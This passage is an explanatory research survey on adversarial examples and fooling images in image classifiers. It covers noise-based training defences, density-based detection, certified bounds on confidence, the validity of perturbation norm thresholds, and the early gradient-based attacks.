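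To test the mechanism in practice, Hein and colleagues generated 10,000 uniform noise images and searched for the smallest factor α, starting from 1, that each image had to be multiplied by for the classifier to give 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for networks trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (small colour photographs of house numbers).

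Most of the scaled images contained values above the permitted maximum, so the researchers also tested versions with those values reduced to the maximum. On CIFAR-10, the standard network still gave 99.9% of these versions a confidence above 95%. The figures for the other three datasets were between 98.7% and 99.9%.

The theorem does not predict this second result, which concerns valid images. The images are also no longer ordinary static. At the median CIFAR-10 factor of 8.1, about 88% of the colour values in uniform noise end up at the maximum, so roughly two thirds of the pixels are pure white. The search also used the classifier, although it adjusted only one number per image. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can easily reach confident errors from noise within the valid range, without choosing thousands of pixels separately.

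### Transformers and normalised networks

The proof requires a network that is linear within each of finitely many regions. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, preserves this condition because it becomes a fixed rescaling once training ends. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, breaks it because, for each image, it subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their spread. Doubling those outputs also doubles the spread, so the result stays the same.

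*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that this cancellation limits a network's average output in an idealised setting. The proof covers infinitely wide networks that learn to predict a number rather than a class, and it averages over their random starting weights. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit away from the data. With one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the average output stays below a finite bound for every input, whatever the training set.

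Ziomek and colleagues ran small experiments with ordinary networks, and the results fit the theory. After training on points from a sine wave, a straight line or a parabola, a standard network's output continued the local trend in a straight line beyond the data, while the outputs of networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off. But the guarantee depends on how gradient descent sets the weights. The researchers also show that no single bound covers all the weight settings that fit the training data equally well.

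A network with bounded outputs can still be very confident. With ten classes, a logit that leads every other by 6.8 gives 99% confidence, and a bound on the logits could easily allow a larger lead. Layer normalisation removes the reason for confidence to approach 100% as distance grows without limit, but it does not determine how confident the network is on strange images at a moderate distance.

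Direct evidence on transformers is mixed. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark for unfamiliar medical records, includes a test on two-dimensional points. In that test, a plain network and a residual network became more confident with distance from the training data, while the confidence of a transformer designed for tables rose in some directions and fell in others. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that moving an image away from a decision boundary steadily raises the confidence of convolutional networks but not that of vision transformers.

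Transformers also show the overconfidence that the theorem was meant to explain, although the theorem does not apply to them. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, describe vision transformers as prone to overconfidence. They attribute this to the standard attention step, which barely preserves the distances between inputs when those inputs can be arbitrarily large, and they propose a replacement that limits how fast its output can change. In several of Gupta and colleagues' searches, the transformer ViT-B/16 also gave fooling images a median confidence of 95% or more.

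### Training on noise and on worst-case noise

If training on photographs leaves a network's confidence on other images unconstrained, a natural remedy is to constrain it directly. Nguyen and colleagues had tried this by adding a class for fooling images. Hein and colleagues kept the original classes and trained the network to assign them equal probability when shown noise.

They call the simpler version confidence enhancing data augmentation, or CEDA. Its loss is

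average over training images of [−log p(correct label)] + λ × average over noise images z of [log c(z)],

where c(z) is the confidence the network gives to z. The first term is the usual training loss. The second is lowest when all K classes get 1/K. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, log c is −0.41, and equal logits bring it down to −1.10. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1, which makes half of every training batch noise.

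CEDA controls the confidence only at the noise images that happen to come up in training, and high-confidence images may lie close to them. Adversarial confidence enhanced training, or ACET, therefore replaces log c(z) with

the maximum of log c(u) over all images u within ε of z.

The distance is the L∞ norm, so no pixel value may differ from the original noise by more than ε. Hein and colleagues used ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 of the 255 brightness levels. A change this large could turn a photograph into a different picture, but it leaves noise as noise. The exact maximum is too hard to compute, so the program approximates it with 40 small steps along the input gradient, each followed by a correction that keeps the image within the limit. Training then lowers the confidence on the resulting image.

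The noise in these experiments is not raw static. Half of the images began as uniform random values and half as training images with their pixels shuffled. The researchers then blurred them all and stretched the contrast to the full range. For the test on optimised noise, they gave the search 200 steps instead of 40. These are the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
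|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| Mean confidence on CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Mean confidence on noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Mean confidence on noise optimised within 0.3 per pixel | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Mean confidence on house numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Mean confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

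With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%. CEDA reaches it on noise but fails almost completely once a search optimises that noise to raise confidence. ACET stays close to 10% in both cases, without a higher test error. A confidence cut-off that keeps 95% of the genuine test images would let through 98.3% of the optimised noise with CEDA and 0.8% with ACET.

Neither method made the CIFAR-10 network less confident on unfamiliar photographs from CIFAR-100. Training on noise apparently lowers confidence on images that have the coarse statistics of noise or little in common with the training classes, but a photograph of an unfamiliar animal still shares fur, grass and sky with photographs of familiar ones. On MNIST, ACET lowered the mean confidence on handwritten letters only from 82.1% to 75.2%. Low confidence would not always be right for letters, since some, such as "o" and "i",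 can look exactly like digits.

The theorem still applies to networks trained with ACET, because ACET changes a ReLU network's weights and not the kind of function it computes. When Hein and colleagues repeated the scaling experiment on CIFAR-10 with ACET, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 but remained finite. On MNIST it rose to about 3 × 10¹⁵. The projected images matter more in practice. ACET cut the share of them above 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.7% to zero on MNIST, but on SVHN the share was still 50.2%.

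The test on optimised noise also let the search change each pixel by at most 0.3, the limit used in training. The evolutionary searches that produced the original fooling images had no such limit, so ACET's 11.2% does not predict how it would perform against them.

### Rejecting images of low density

Nguyen and colleagues proposed using a generative model to estimate p(image), the probability density of an image, and lowering the classifier's confidence wherever that density is low. They could not test the idea in 2014 because generative models did not yet scale to datasets like ImageNet. The idea assumes that a generative model will assign a low density to out-of-distribution images, including fooling images.

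Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this assumption can fail badly. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes an image's exact density, on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured densities in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

| Images shown to Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension |
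|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| Uniform grey image | 0.589 |
| Random images | 15.773 |

The Glow model gave images of house numbers, which it had never trained on, a higher density than the CIFAR-10 photographs it had trained on. The gap was about 1 bit for each of 3,072 pixel values, or some 3,060 bits per image. A filter that rejected low-density images would reject CIFAR-10 photographs before house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same ordering, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. The effect ran in only one direction, as a Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers.

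Nalisnick and colleagues trace the result to pixel statistics. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house-number pixels vary less, so these images sit close to the centre of the CIFAR-10 distribution. An approximate calculation for a simplified version of Glow predicts that the less varied images get the higher density whatever weights the model has learned. Reducing an image's contrast, which moves its pixel values towards mid-grey, also raised its density.

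The objection applies to some fooling images more than others. A density filter would easily reject plain static, because random images got by far the lowest density in the table. It is less clear whether the filter would reject smooth images. Nalisnick and colleagues did not test fooling images such as the striped "school bus", but their findings suggest that its flat areas of colour would raise its density while its strong contrast would lower it. The nearly black images that Gupta and colleagues produced could plausibly pass, because they consist mostly of constant areas.

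A later study, *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019), also found that likelihood does not reliably identify unfamiliar images. It recommends comparing deep generative models with much simpler ones, such as a normal distribution fitted to the same data.

An image can have a high probability density and still be atypical. If 3,072 numbers are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the point of highest density has every number equal to 0, but draws nearly always lie at a distance of about 55 from it. A uniform grey image may likewise have a high density but be unlike typical photographs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed testing whether the likelihood of new inputs is usual for the training distribution, which flags unusually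 high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several, but not all, of the difficult cases from the earlier paper. An attacker with access to the density model might still be able to adjust a fooling image until its likelihood was ordinary.

### Proving that confidence stays low

A failed attack shows only that one search found no high-confidence image. A certificate is stronger because it proves an upper limit on the classifier's confidence for every image in a stated region. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) introduced Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), a classifier with such certificates.

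CCU combines an ordinary network with two density models, one for the images of the task and one for a broad collection of other images. With m classes, the final probability of a label is

[p(label | image) × d_in + (1/m) × d_out] / (d_in + d_out),

where d_in and d_out are the densities from the two models and p(label | image) comes from the network. Suppose the network is 100% confident in one of ten classes. If d_in is 100 times d_out, the final confidence is 99.1%. If d_out is 100 times d_in, it is 10.9%. The label never changes, only the confidence.

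Meinke and Hein built both density models from Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped bumps around 100 centres. These are much weaker models of images than Glow, but their behaviour far from the data is easy to calculate. The bumps for the other images are always wider than those for the task images, so d_out outweighs d_in far from the data in every direction. The confidence therefore provably tends to 1/m, even though the network inside CCU is an ordinary ReLU network. A similar calculation gives an upper bound on the confidence throughout a ball around any given image.

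They used these balls to test other methods of detecting unfamiliar images. Around each of 200 uniform noise images, they took the largest ball in which CCU provably gives no more than 1.1 times the minimum confidence, or 11% for ten classes. They then searched each ball for the image that best fooled each detector, using 500 gradient steps from 50 starting points. For CIFAR-10, the table gives the chance that a detector ranks a genuine image as more familiar than a noise image, which would be 50% by guessing.

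| Detector | Uniform noise | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a standard network | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| Average of five networks | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| ODIN (temperature scaling plus a small gradient step) | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Mahalanobis (distance from each class in the network's features) | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure (training for even probabilities on other photographs) | 98.8% | 0.0% |
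| ACET | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| CCU | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Most of these detectors separate ordinary noise from photographs almost perfectly but fail completely on noise found by a search, so a good score on random noise doesn't show that a detector will catch fooling images. The comparison favours CCU because the researchers chose balls in which its success was already proved. ACET did nearly as well without that advantage, although the search succeeded against it on 3.0% of the noise images for SVHN and 3.5% for CIFAR-100.

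CCU is weaker closer to the training data, because Gaussian mixtures cannot distinguish photographs of familiar and unfamiliar objects precisely enough to give useful certificates. An earlier method, GOOD, certified photographs of unfamiliar objects, but only with fairly shallow networks, which reached about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and did not scale to ImageNet.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this loss of accuracy by separating the two jobs. Their system, ProoD, has one network of any design to choose the label and a smaller one to estimate the probability q that the image belongs to the task at all. The final probability of a label is

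q × p(label | image) + (1 − q)/K.

Even if an attacker drives the first, larger network to 100% confidence, the final confidence over K classes cannot exceed q + (1 − q)/K. With ten classes, if q is provably at most 5% throughout a region, the final confidence there is at most 14.5%. Only the smaller network needs a certificate, so the larger one loses little accuracy.

ProoD certifies q with interval bound propagation, which starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel may take within the threshold and works out the lowest and highest possible output of each layer in turn. The training loss includes the resulting upper limit, so the network learns to keep it low around unfamiliar images. The smaller network's final-layer weights are also all negative, so its score falls as its internal values grow along a ray. This prevents confidence from rising towards 100% far from the data.

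Meinke and colleagues also broke two earlier published defences by adapting the attack to them, which is a reason to trust a proof more than failed attacks as evidence that a defence works. But a certificate around one noise image covers only images within the threshold distance of it. A search that can change every pixel by any amount can look for high confidence beyond that distance. ProoD also doesn't protect against altered photographs of familiar objects. Meinke and colleagues chose to leave these out because making a classifier robust to them usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered photographs.

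## What a threshold on a perturbation does and does not guarantee

Fooling images show nothing that people recognise, so any confident label for one is an error. An altered photograph is harder to judge, because a large enough alteration can turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, making "dog" the right label. Researchers therefore count a changed label as an error only if the alteration stays within a threshold, written ε (epsilon).

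### The allowed set

Let x be the original image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and let δ (delta) be the list of changes to those values, so the perturbed image is x + δ. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) gives the usual conditions. Every value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image, and the norm of δ must be at most the threshold ε.

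The norm measures the size of the change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three norms that attacks commonly use. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once even if all three of its values change, while some other researchers count each value separately.

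The four-pixel example (56, 231, 24 and 2), which a linear classifier labels "dog", shows how the three measures can disagree. The sizes below are in brightness levels, and dividing the L∞ and L2 figures by 255 converts them to the 0-to-1 scale.

| New pixel values | Label | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66, 241, 34, 12 | dog | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| 56, 215, 24, 255 | cat | 253 | 253.5 | 2 |
| 0, 122, 0, 111 | cat | 109 | 165.8 | 4 |

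Changing a single pixel cannot produce the label "cat", so the second row, which changes two pixels, has the lowest L0 norm that works. The third row has the lowest L∞ norm that works when brightness can change only in whole levels. It changes every pixel, by at most 109 levels. An L0 threshold of 2 would allow the second image and forbid the third, and an L∞ threshold of 110 would do the opposite.

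The image must also stay valid, so in the third row the first and third pixels stop at 0 after falling by only 56 and 24. If pixel values could be negative, moving all four pixels by 76 levels would have been enough.

### The smallest change and the fixed threshold

An attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) and x + δ being a valid image.

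Or the attacker can fix ε in advance and look for any perturbation within it that does enough damage:

maximise loss(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ being a valid image.

Szegedy and colleagues, who first reported adversarial examples in image classifiers, addressed a version of the first problem with the L2 norm and a chosen wrong label. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which addresses the second. Carlini and Wagner stress that this method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change.

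The first problem gives a distance for each image, and the second gives only a yes or no. In the four-pixel example, the L∞ distance is 109 levels, so the answer is no for a threshold of 100 and yes for 120. The exact distances for all test images therefore determine robust accuracy, the share of images still labelled correctly, at every threshold. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) uses this connection to score an attack that seeks small perturbations, measuring the accuracy that remains at chosen thresholds. Accuracy at a single threshold, such as 8/255, does not determine the distances or even the accuracy at 9/255.

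Both kinds of result depend on how well the attack searches. Finding a perturbation proves only that the smallest one that fools the classifier is no larger. For one adversarially trained MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's attack found perturbations with a median L2 norm of 3.24. The new attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reduced the median to 1.15, which showed that the older figure had overestimated the perturbation needed to fool the network by a factor of nearly three.

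Testing with a weak attack overestimates robust accuracy, because it leaves more labels unchanged than a stronger attack would. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than first reported. They also point out that even an exact robust accuracy would be an average over test images, not a guarantee for any particular image.

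### How large the customary thresholds are

A common L∞ threshold ε for colour photographs is 8/255, or about 0.031. It lets each red, green and blue value rise or fall by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. If all n values change by the full ε, the L2 norm of the perturbation is ε√n, so the same L∞ threshold allows a larger L2 change in a larger image.

| Images | L∞ threshold | Brightness levels | L2 norm if every value moves that far |
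|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 colour | 8/255 | 8 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 colour | 8/255 | 8 | 12.2 |
| MNIST, 28×28 greyscale | 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.4 |

The same L2 threshold allows very different changes. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 1.74 is just enough to turn one black pixel white, since that changes three values by 1 each and √3 is about 1.73. On a 224×224 image, 12.2 is enough to turn 49 black pixels white. Those pixels could be scattered or form a solid 7×7 square, because the norm doesn't depend on where the changed pixels are. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) criticises norms for this, since pixels along edges matter more to people than others.

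Goodfellow and colleagues justified the first L∞ thresholds by noting that an 8-bit image discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to smaller changes. Their ImageNet demonstration used an ε of 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest bit of the image after the network converted the pixel values. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this choice of norm "reasonable but arbitrary", because people also respond to how many pixels change.

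For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25. They argued that each pixel essentially represents "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate perturbations within a range of width 0.5, and they reported that people read such digits without difficulty. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.1, but on preprocessed pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this threshold is not comparable with 8/255, which is on a scale from 0 to 1.

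Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks with a threshold of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, and these became standard test settings. Neither number follows from the earlier arguments. Eight levels is well above the precision of an 8-bit image, and 0.3 in each direction spans a range of 0.6, wider than the 0.5 that Goodfellow and colleagues had argued for. L2 thresholds have no better justification. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, found no published upper limit for changes that people would not notice, so they chose an L2 threshold of 6 for CIFAR-10 by experiment.

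Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a better argument for preferring L∞ to L2 on MNIST. He compared digits of different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. In one of the closest pairs, a 7 and a 9 are 3.21 apart in L2 and 0.996 apart in L∞. Moving every pixel of the 7 up or down by 0.3 at random would leave it readable but put it 8.4 away from the original in L2 and 0.3 away in L∞. L2 therefore places the 9 closer to the 7 than the noisy copy, while L∞ correctly places the noisy copy closer. Goodfellow adds that L0 and L1, the sum of the absolute changes, can do better than L∞ in other examples.

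### The argument that a small threshold preserves the true class

A threshold supports a claim about errors through a short argument:

1. The original image shows an object of class y.
2. Every valid image within ε of it also shows an object of class y.
3. A classifier that gives any of those images a different label is therefore wrong.

The first premise is safe to assume for most test images, and the conclusion follows from the two premises, so the argument depends on the second. The second premise can hold even when the change is visible, since a photograph of a goldfinch with speckles added still shows a goldfinch. But ε must be smaller than the distance to the nearest image of another class, and that distance varies from image to image.

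The second premise must fail at an L∞ threshold of 0.5. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of 0.5, so a uniform grey square is within the threshold of every image. To be fully robust on MNIST, a classifier would have to give this square all ten digit labels. It can give only one, so it must fail on every test digit of the other nine classes, and no training method could raise robust accuracy much above 10%. The same reasoning applies to colour photographs.

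When the perturbation limit is below 0.5, the original strokes remain slightly brighter than the original background, and a program can detect this even when a person sees something else. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1. A classifier can therefore remove most small changes by first rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. An ordinary network with this step was about as robust as the one that Madry and colleagues had specially trained.

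Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, point out the flaw in a classifier that first rounds pixel values to 0 or 1. If someone adds the missing strokes of a 4 to a picture of a 1, at a brightness of 0.49, a person sees a 4 with some faint lines. The rounding that makes the classifier robust to changes of almost 0.5 also erases the new strokes, so the classifier still labels the picture "1" with the original confidence.

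### Classifiers that keep the label when the digit changes

Jacobsen and colleagues call such a case an invariance-based adversarial example. The true class changes but the classifier's label does not, which is the reverse of what happens in an ordinary adversarial example.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues measured how often this can happen within thresholds that MNIST research uses. Their program took a test digit and searched for a training digit of another class that closely resembled it once the training digit was slightly rotated, shifted or otherwise distorted. It then changed the test digit to look more like the distorted training digit, as far as the threshold allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the threshold.

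Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. The researchers counted a change of class only if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit.

| Alteration | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, by program (about 25 of 784 pixels) | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by program | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

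The second premise is therefore false for a substantial share of MNIST digits at the usual threshold of 0.3, and for most of them at 0.4. The problem remains even when a network's robustness is mathematically proven. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4, meaning that for 87% of test digits the network gives the correct label and no change within 0.4 can make it give a different one. On the program's 100 images at this threshold, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed among the ten digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's label stays the same, even when the image has changed enough that the label should change too.

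Robust networks also did worse than an undefended one. Among the images at 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on none. Only 21 of the program's images at 0.3 had changed class, so these percentages are imprecise. But Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at thresholds from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the training threshold rose. Even networks trained at thresholds below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these images than the undefended one.

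Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because MNIST contains few ambiguous digits. Its images are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so crude features can predict the class. For example, the number of bright pixels is a poor way to tell whether handwriting in general shows an 8, but it is a fairly good predictor within MNIST, and changes of up to 0.4 hardly affect the count. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the robust networks' labels match people's more often, but the networks trained at large thresholds still did worse than the undefended network.

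For photographs, the evidence that a small perturbation can change the object shown depends on the norm. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. The change had an L2 norm of 19, and random noise of the same norm was imperceptible. Jacobsen and colleagues removed a tennis ball from a photograph, leaving a strawberry. That change had an L2 norm of 23.2, while a nearly imperceptible change to the same photograph had a norm of 24.3. A classifier that ignored every change with an L2 norm of that size would also ignore the object's disappearance. An L∞ threshold of 8/255 would exclude both changes, because they alter some pixels by far more than 8 levels.

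The L∞ counterexamples on photographs use larger thresholds. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern within 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower-curtain print and CIFAR-10 images that change from one class towards another within 32/255. Sharif and colleagues asked people to label CIFAR-10 images altered by at most 0.1, or about 25/255. People labelled 91% of the originals correctly, and 36% of the images altered to mislead people as well as a network. This drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than a change of class, because many of the altered images may have been hard to recognise.

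These thresholds are two to four times 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. At 8/255, the second premise is plausible for most photographs, but it is still an assumption, and the MNIST results are a reason to test it with people before raising the threshold.

### Attackers who ignore the threshold

Using a threshold to measure security also assumes that every alteration an attacker would use lies within it. This is false even for slight shifts and rotations. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly so that a network labelled them "cat" and "truck". Both animals are still easy to recognise, but the altered images are at least 15.83 from the originals in L2 and at least 0.87 in L∞, and at least 3,010 of each image's 3,072 values differ.

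Raising the threshold cannot solve this, because any L∞ threshold large enough to include the rotated dog would exceed 0.5 and would therefore also include uniform grey. Networks trained against L∞ perturbations also remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts, according to *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019). In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, rotating MNIST digits by 20 degrees, running a gradient attack and flipping five random pixels per image brought the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' network below 50%.

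Gilmer and colleagues more broadly criticized research that presents small perturbations as a security threat. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film it from a television, because viewers only want to see the fight. Spammers create their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of altering it imperceptibly.

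They tested this on the MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained with a threshold of 0.3. At the time, the network had withstood many attacks within that threshold. Changing only background pixels left the digits readable but reduced accuracy to 0%. Drawing a single line across the digit in a random direction also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts. An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier by raising the error rate on unaltered images.

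Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed in part, arguing that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other classifiers. On this view, errors that an attacker can find in one step using the input gradient are serious even if they make up a negligible fraction of all possible images.

### Why researchers still use norms

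The main argument for a fixed threshold is practical. It extends the label of a test photograph to every image within the threshold, so a program can count errors on millions of altered images without anyone having to label them. Two groups that use the same dataset, norm and ε can compare their results. The set of allowed images also has a simple mathematical description, unlike the set of all images that still look like a particular dog. For L∞, the description is a lowest and a highest value for each pixel, which interval bound propagation requires to prove a limit on a network's output.

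Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge these advantages. They say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended norm thresholds as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions came from training directly on the toy problem, and they did not seem to carry over. Researchers have still continued to study specific norms, as in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026).

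The criticisms affect some uses of a threshold more than others. If a perturbation within 8/255 changes a classifier's label and the photograph still plainly shows the same object, the classifier is wrong, whatever the faults of the norm. One such image is enough to show a weakness. A claim that a classifier is secure is much harder to support, because it requires every image in the set to keep its class and attackers to stay inside the set.

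### Measuring similarity as people see it

One possible replacement for the norm is SSIM, the structural similarity index, which is meant to be closer to human judgement. It compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and gives 1 for identical images. Sharif and colleagues found that it makes both kinds of mistake. The horse and its slightly rotated copy scored only 0.36. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 for one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it.

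Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares a trained neural network's internal responses to two images. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) used it as a substitute for human judges to test whether images that a network treats as the same also look the same. LPIPS and people ranked four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in the same order, but the scores could differ widely. On one test, the lowest-ranked network scored 38.8% with people and 4.0% with LPIPS.

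*Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) reports that LPIPS is also sensitive to shifting an image by one pixel, which people cannot see, and proposes a version that is much less sensitive. *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2022) found that, on rotated images, measures that compare responses position by position failed in slightly under half of the cases, about as often as comparing pixels directly. Measures that ignore position were right in almost all cases. But a measure computed by a neural network may itself be open to adversarial perturbations, and the images within a given LPIPS distance don't form a simple set like the one for L∞, which makes proofs harder.

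Another option is to keep the norm but set a separate threshold for each image. Sharif and colleagues suggest this, but note that people would have to judge every image unless there were an automatic way to choose the thresholds. Jacobsen and colleagues' results also suggest that one threshold cannot suit a whole dataset, since some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others.

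Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect measure of distance between images, one that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, you could classify any new image correctly by storing one labelled example of each class and giving the new image the label of the nearest example.

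## How a perturbation within the threshold changes the predicted class

### The first search for the smallest perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a barely perceptible change to a correctly classified image could make a neural network give it a wrong label of the researchers' choice. They looked for the perturbation δ with the smallest L2 norm that gave an image x the chosen label l. A label changes abruptly at a boundary, so the condition on the label gives a search no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty and solved an easier problem:

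minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The loss is low when the network gives label l a high probability. A larger c keeps the perturbation smaller but makes the label less likely to change. Their program therefore tried several values of c to find the smallest perturbation that produced label l. For each value, it ran box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing and keeps every pixel value within its limits. This would give the exact answer if the loss had a simple bowl shape, but a neural network's loss does not, so the perturbations are only approximately the smallest.

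The search succeeded on every image the researchers tried, for every network they studied. They made AlexNet label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". They measured distortion as the root mean square change in pixel values, with those values scaled from 0 to 1. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness levels.

MNIST digits needed larger changes. The average distortion was 0.058 and 0.065, or roughly 15 and 17 brightness levels, for two networks with two hidden layers. For linear classifiers it ranged from 0.062 to 0.14. The most resistant of these was trained with a heavy penalty on large weights, but it mislabelled 20% of the unaltered test digits.

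Szegedy and colleagues also calculated how much a perturbation could grow as it passes through AlexNet. For each of the eight layers with weights, they computed the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the L2 norm of a change in its input. The factors are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, and their product is about 790,000. This is only an upper limit, because a single change may not grow by the maximum factor in every layer. A small enough limit would have ruled out adversarial perturbations, but one this large doesn't prove that any exist.

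### How many tiny changes add up

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simpler account, which starts from a linear classifier with a list of weights w. Adding a perturbation δ to the image changes the classifier's score by

w · δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

Suppose that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The score rises most if every value moves by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where its weight is negative. Each value then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and the total is

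ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. The L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many values the image has, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, each value contributes only 0.00007, but together they shift the score by

0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5.

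Suppose the score is the dog logit minus the cat logit. A photograph of a cat with a score of −5 gets the label "cat" with 99.3% confidence. The perturbation raises its score to about 5.5, which changes the label to "dog" with 99.6% confidence. An ε of 0.0033, less than one brightness level, would be enough to give the two classes equal probability.

With weights of the same size, the same ε would shift the score of a 28×28 greyscale image by only 0.055. This comparison holds only if weights do not shrink as images get larger. Researchers disagree about how much of deep networks' behaviour the linear argument explains, but the calculation shows that even a linear classifier can be sensitive to tiny changes.

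### Random noise of the same size

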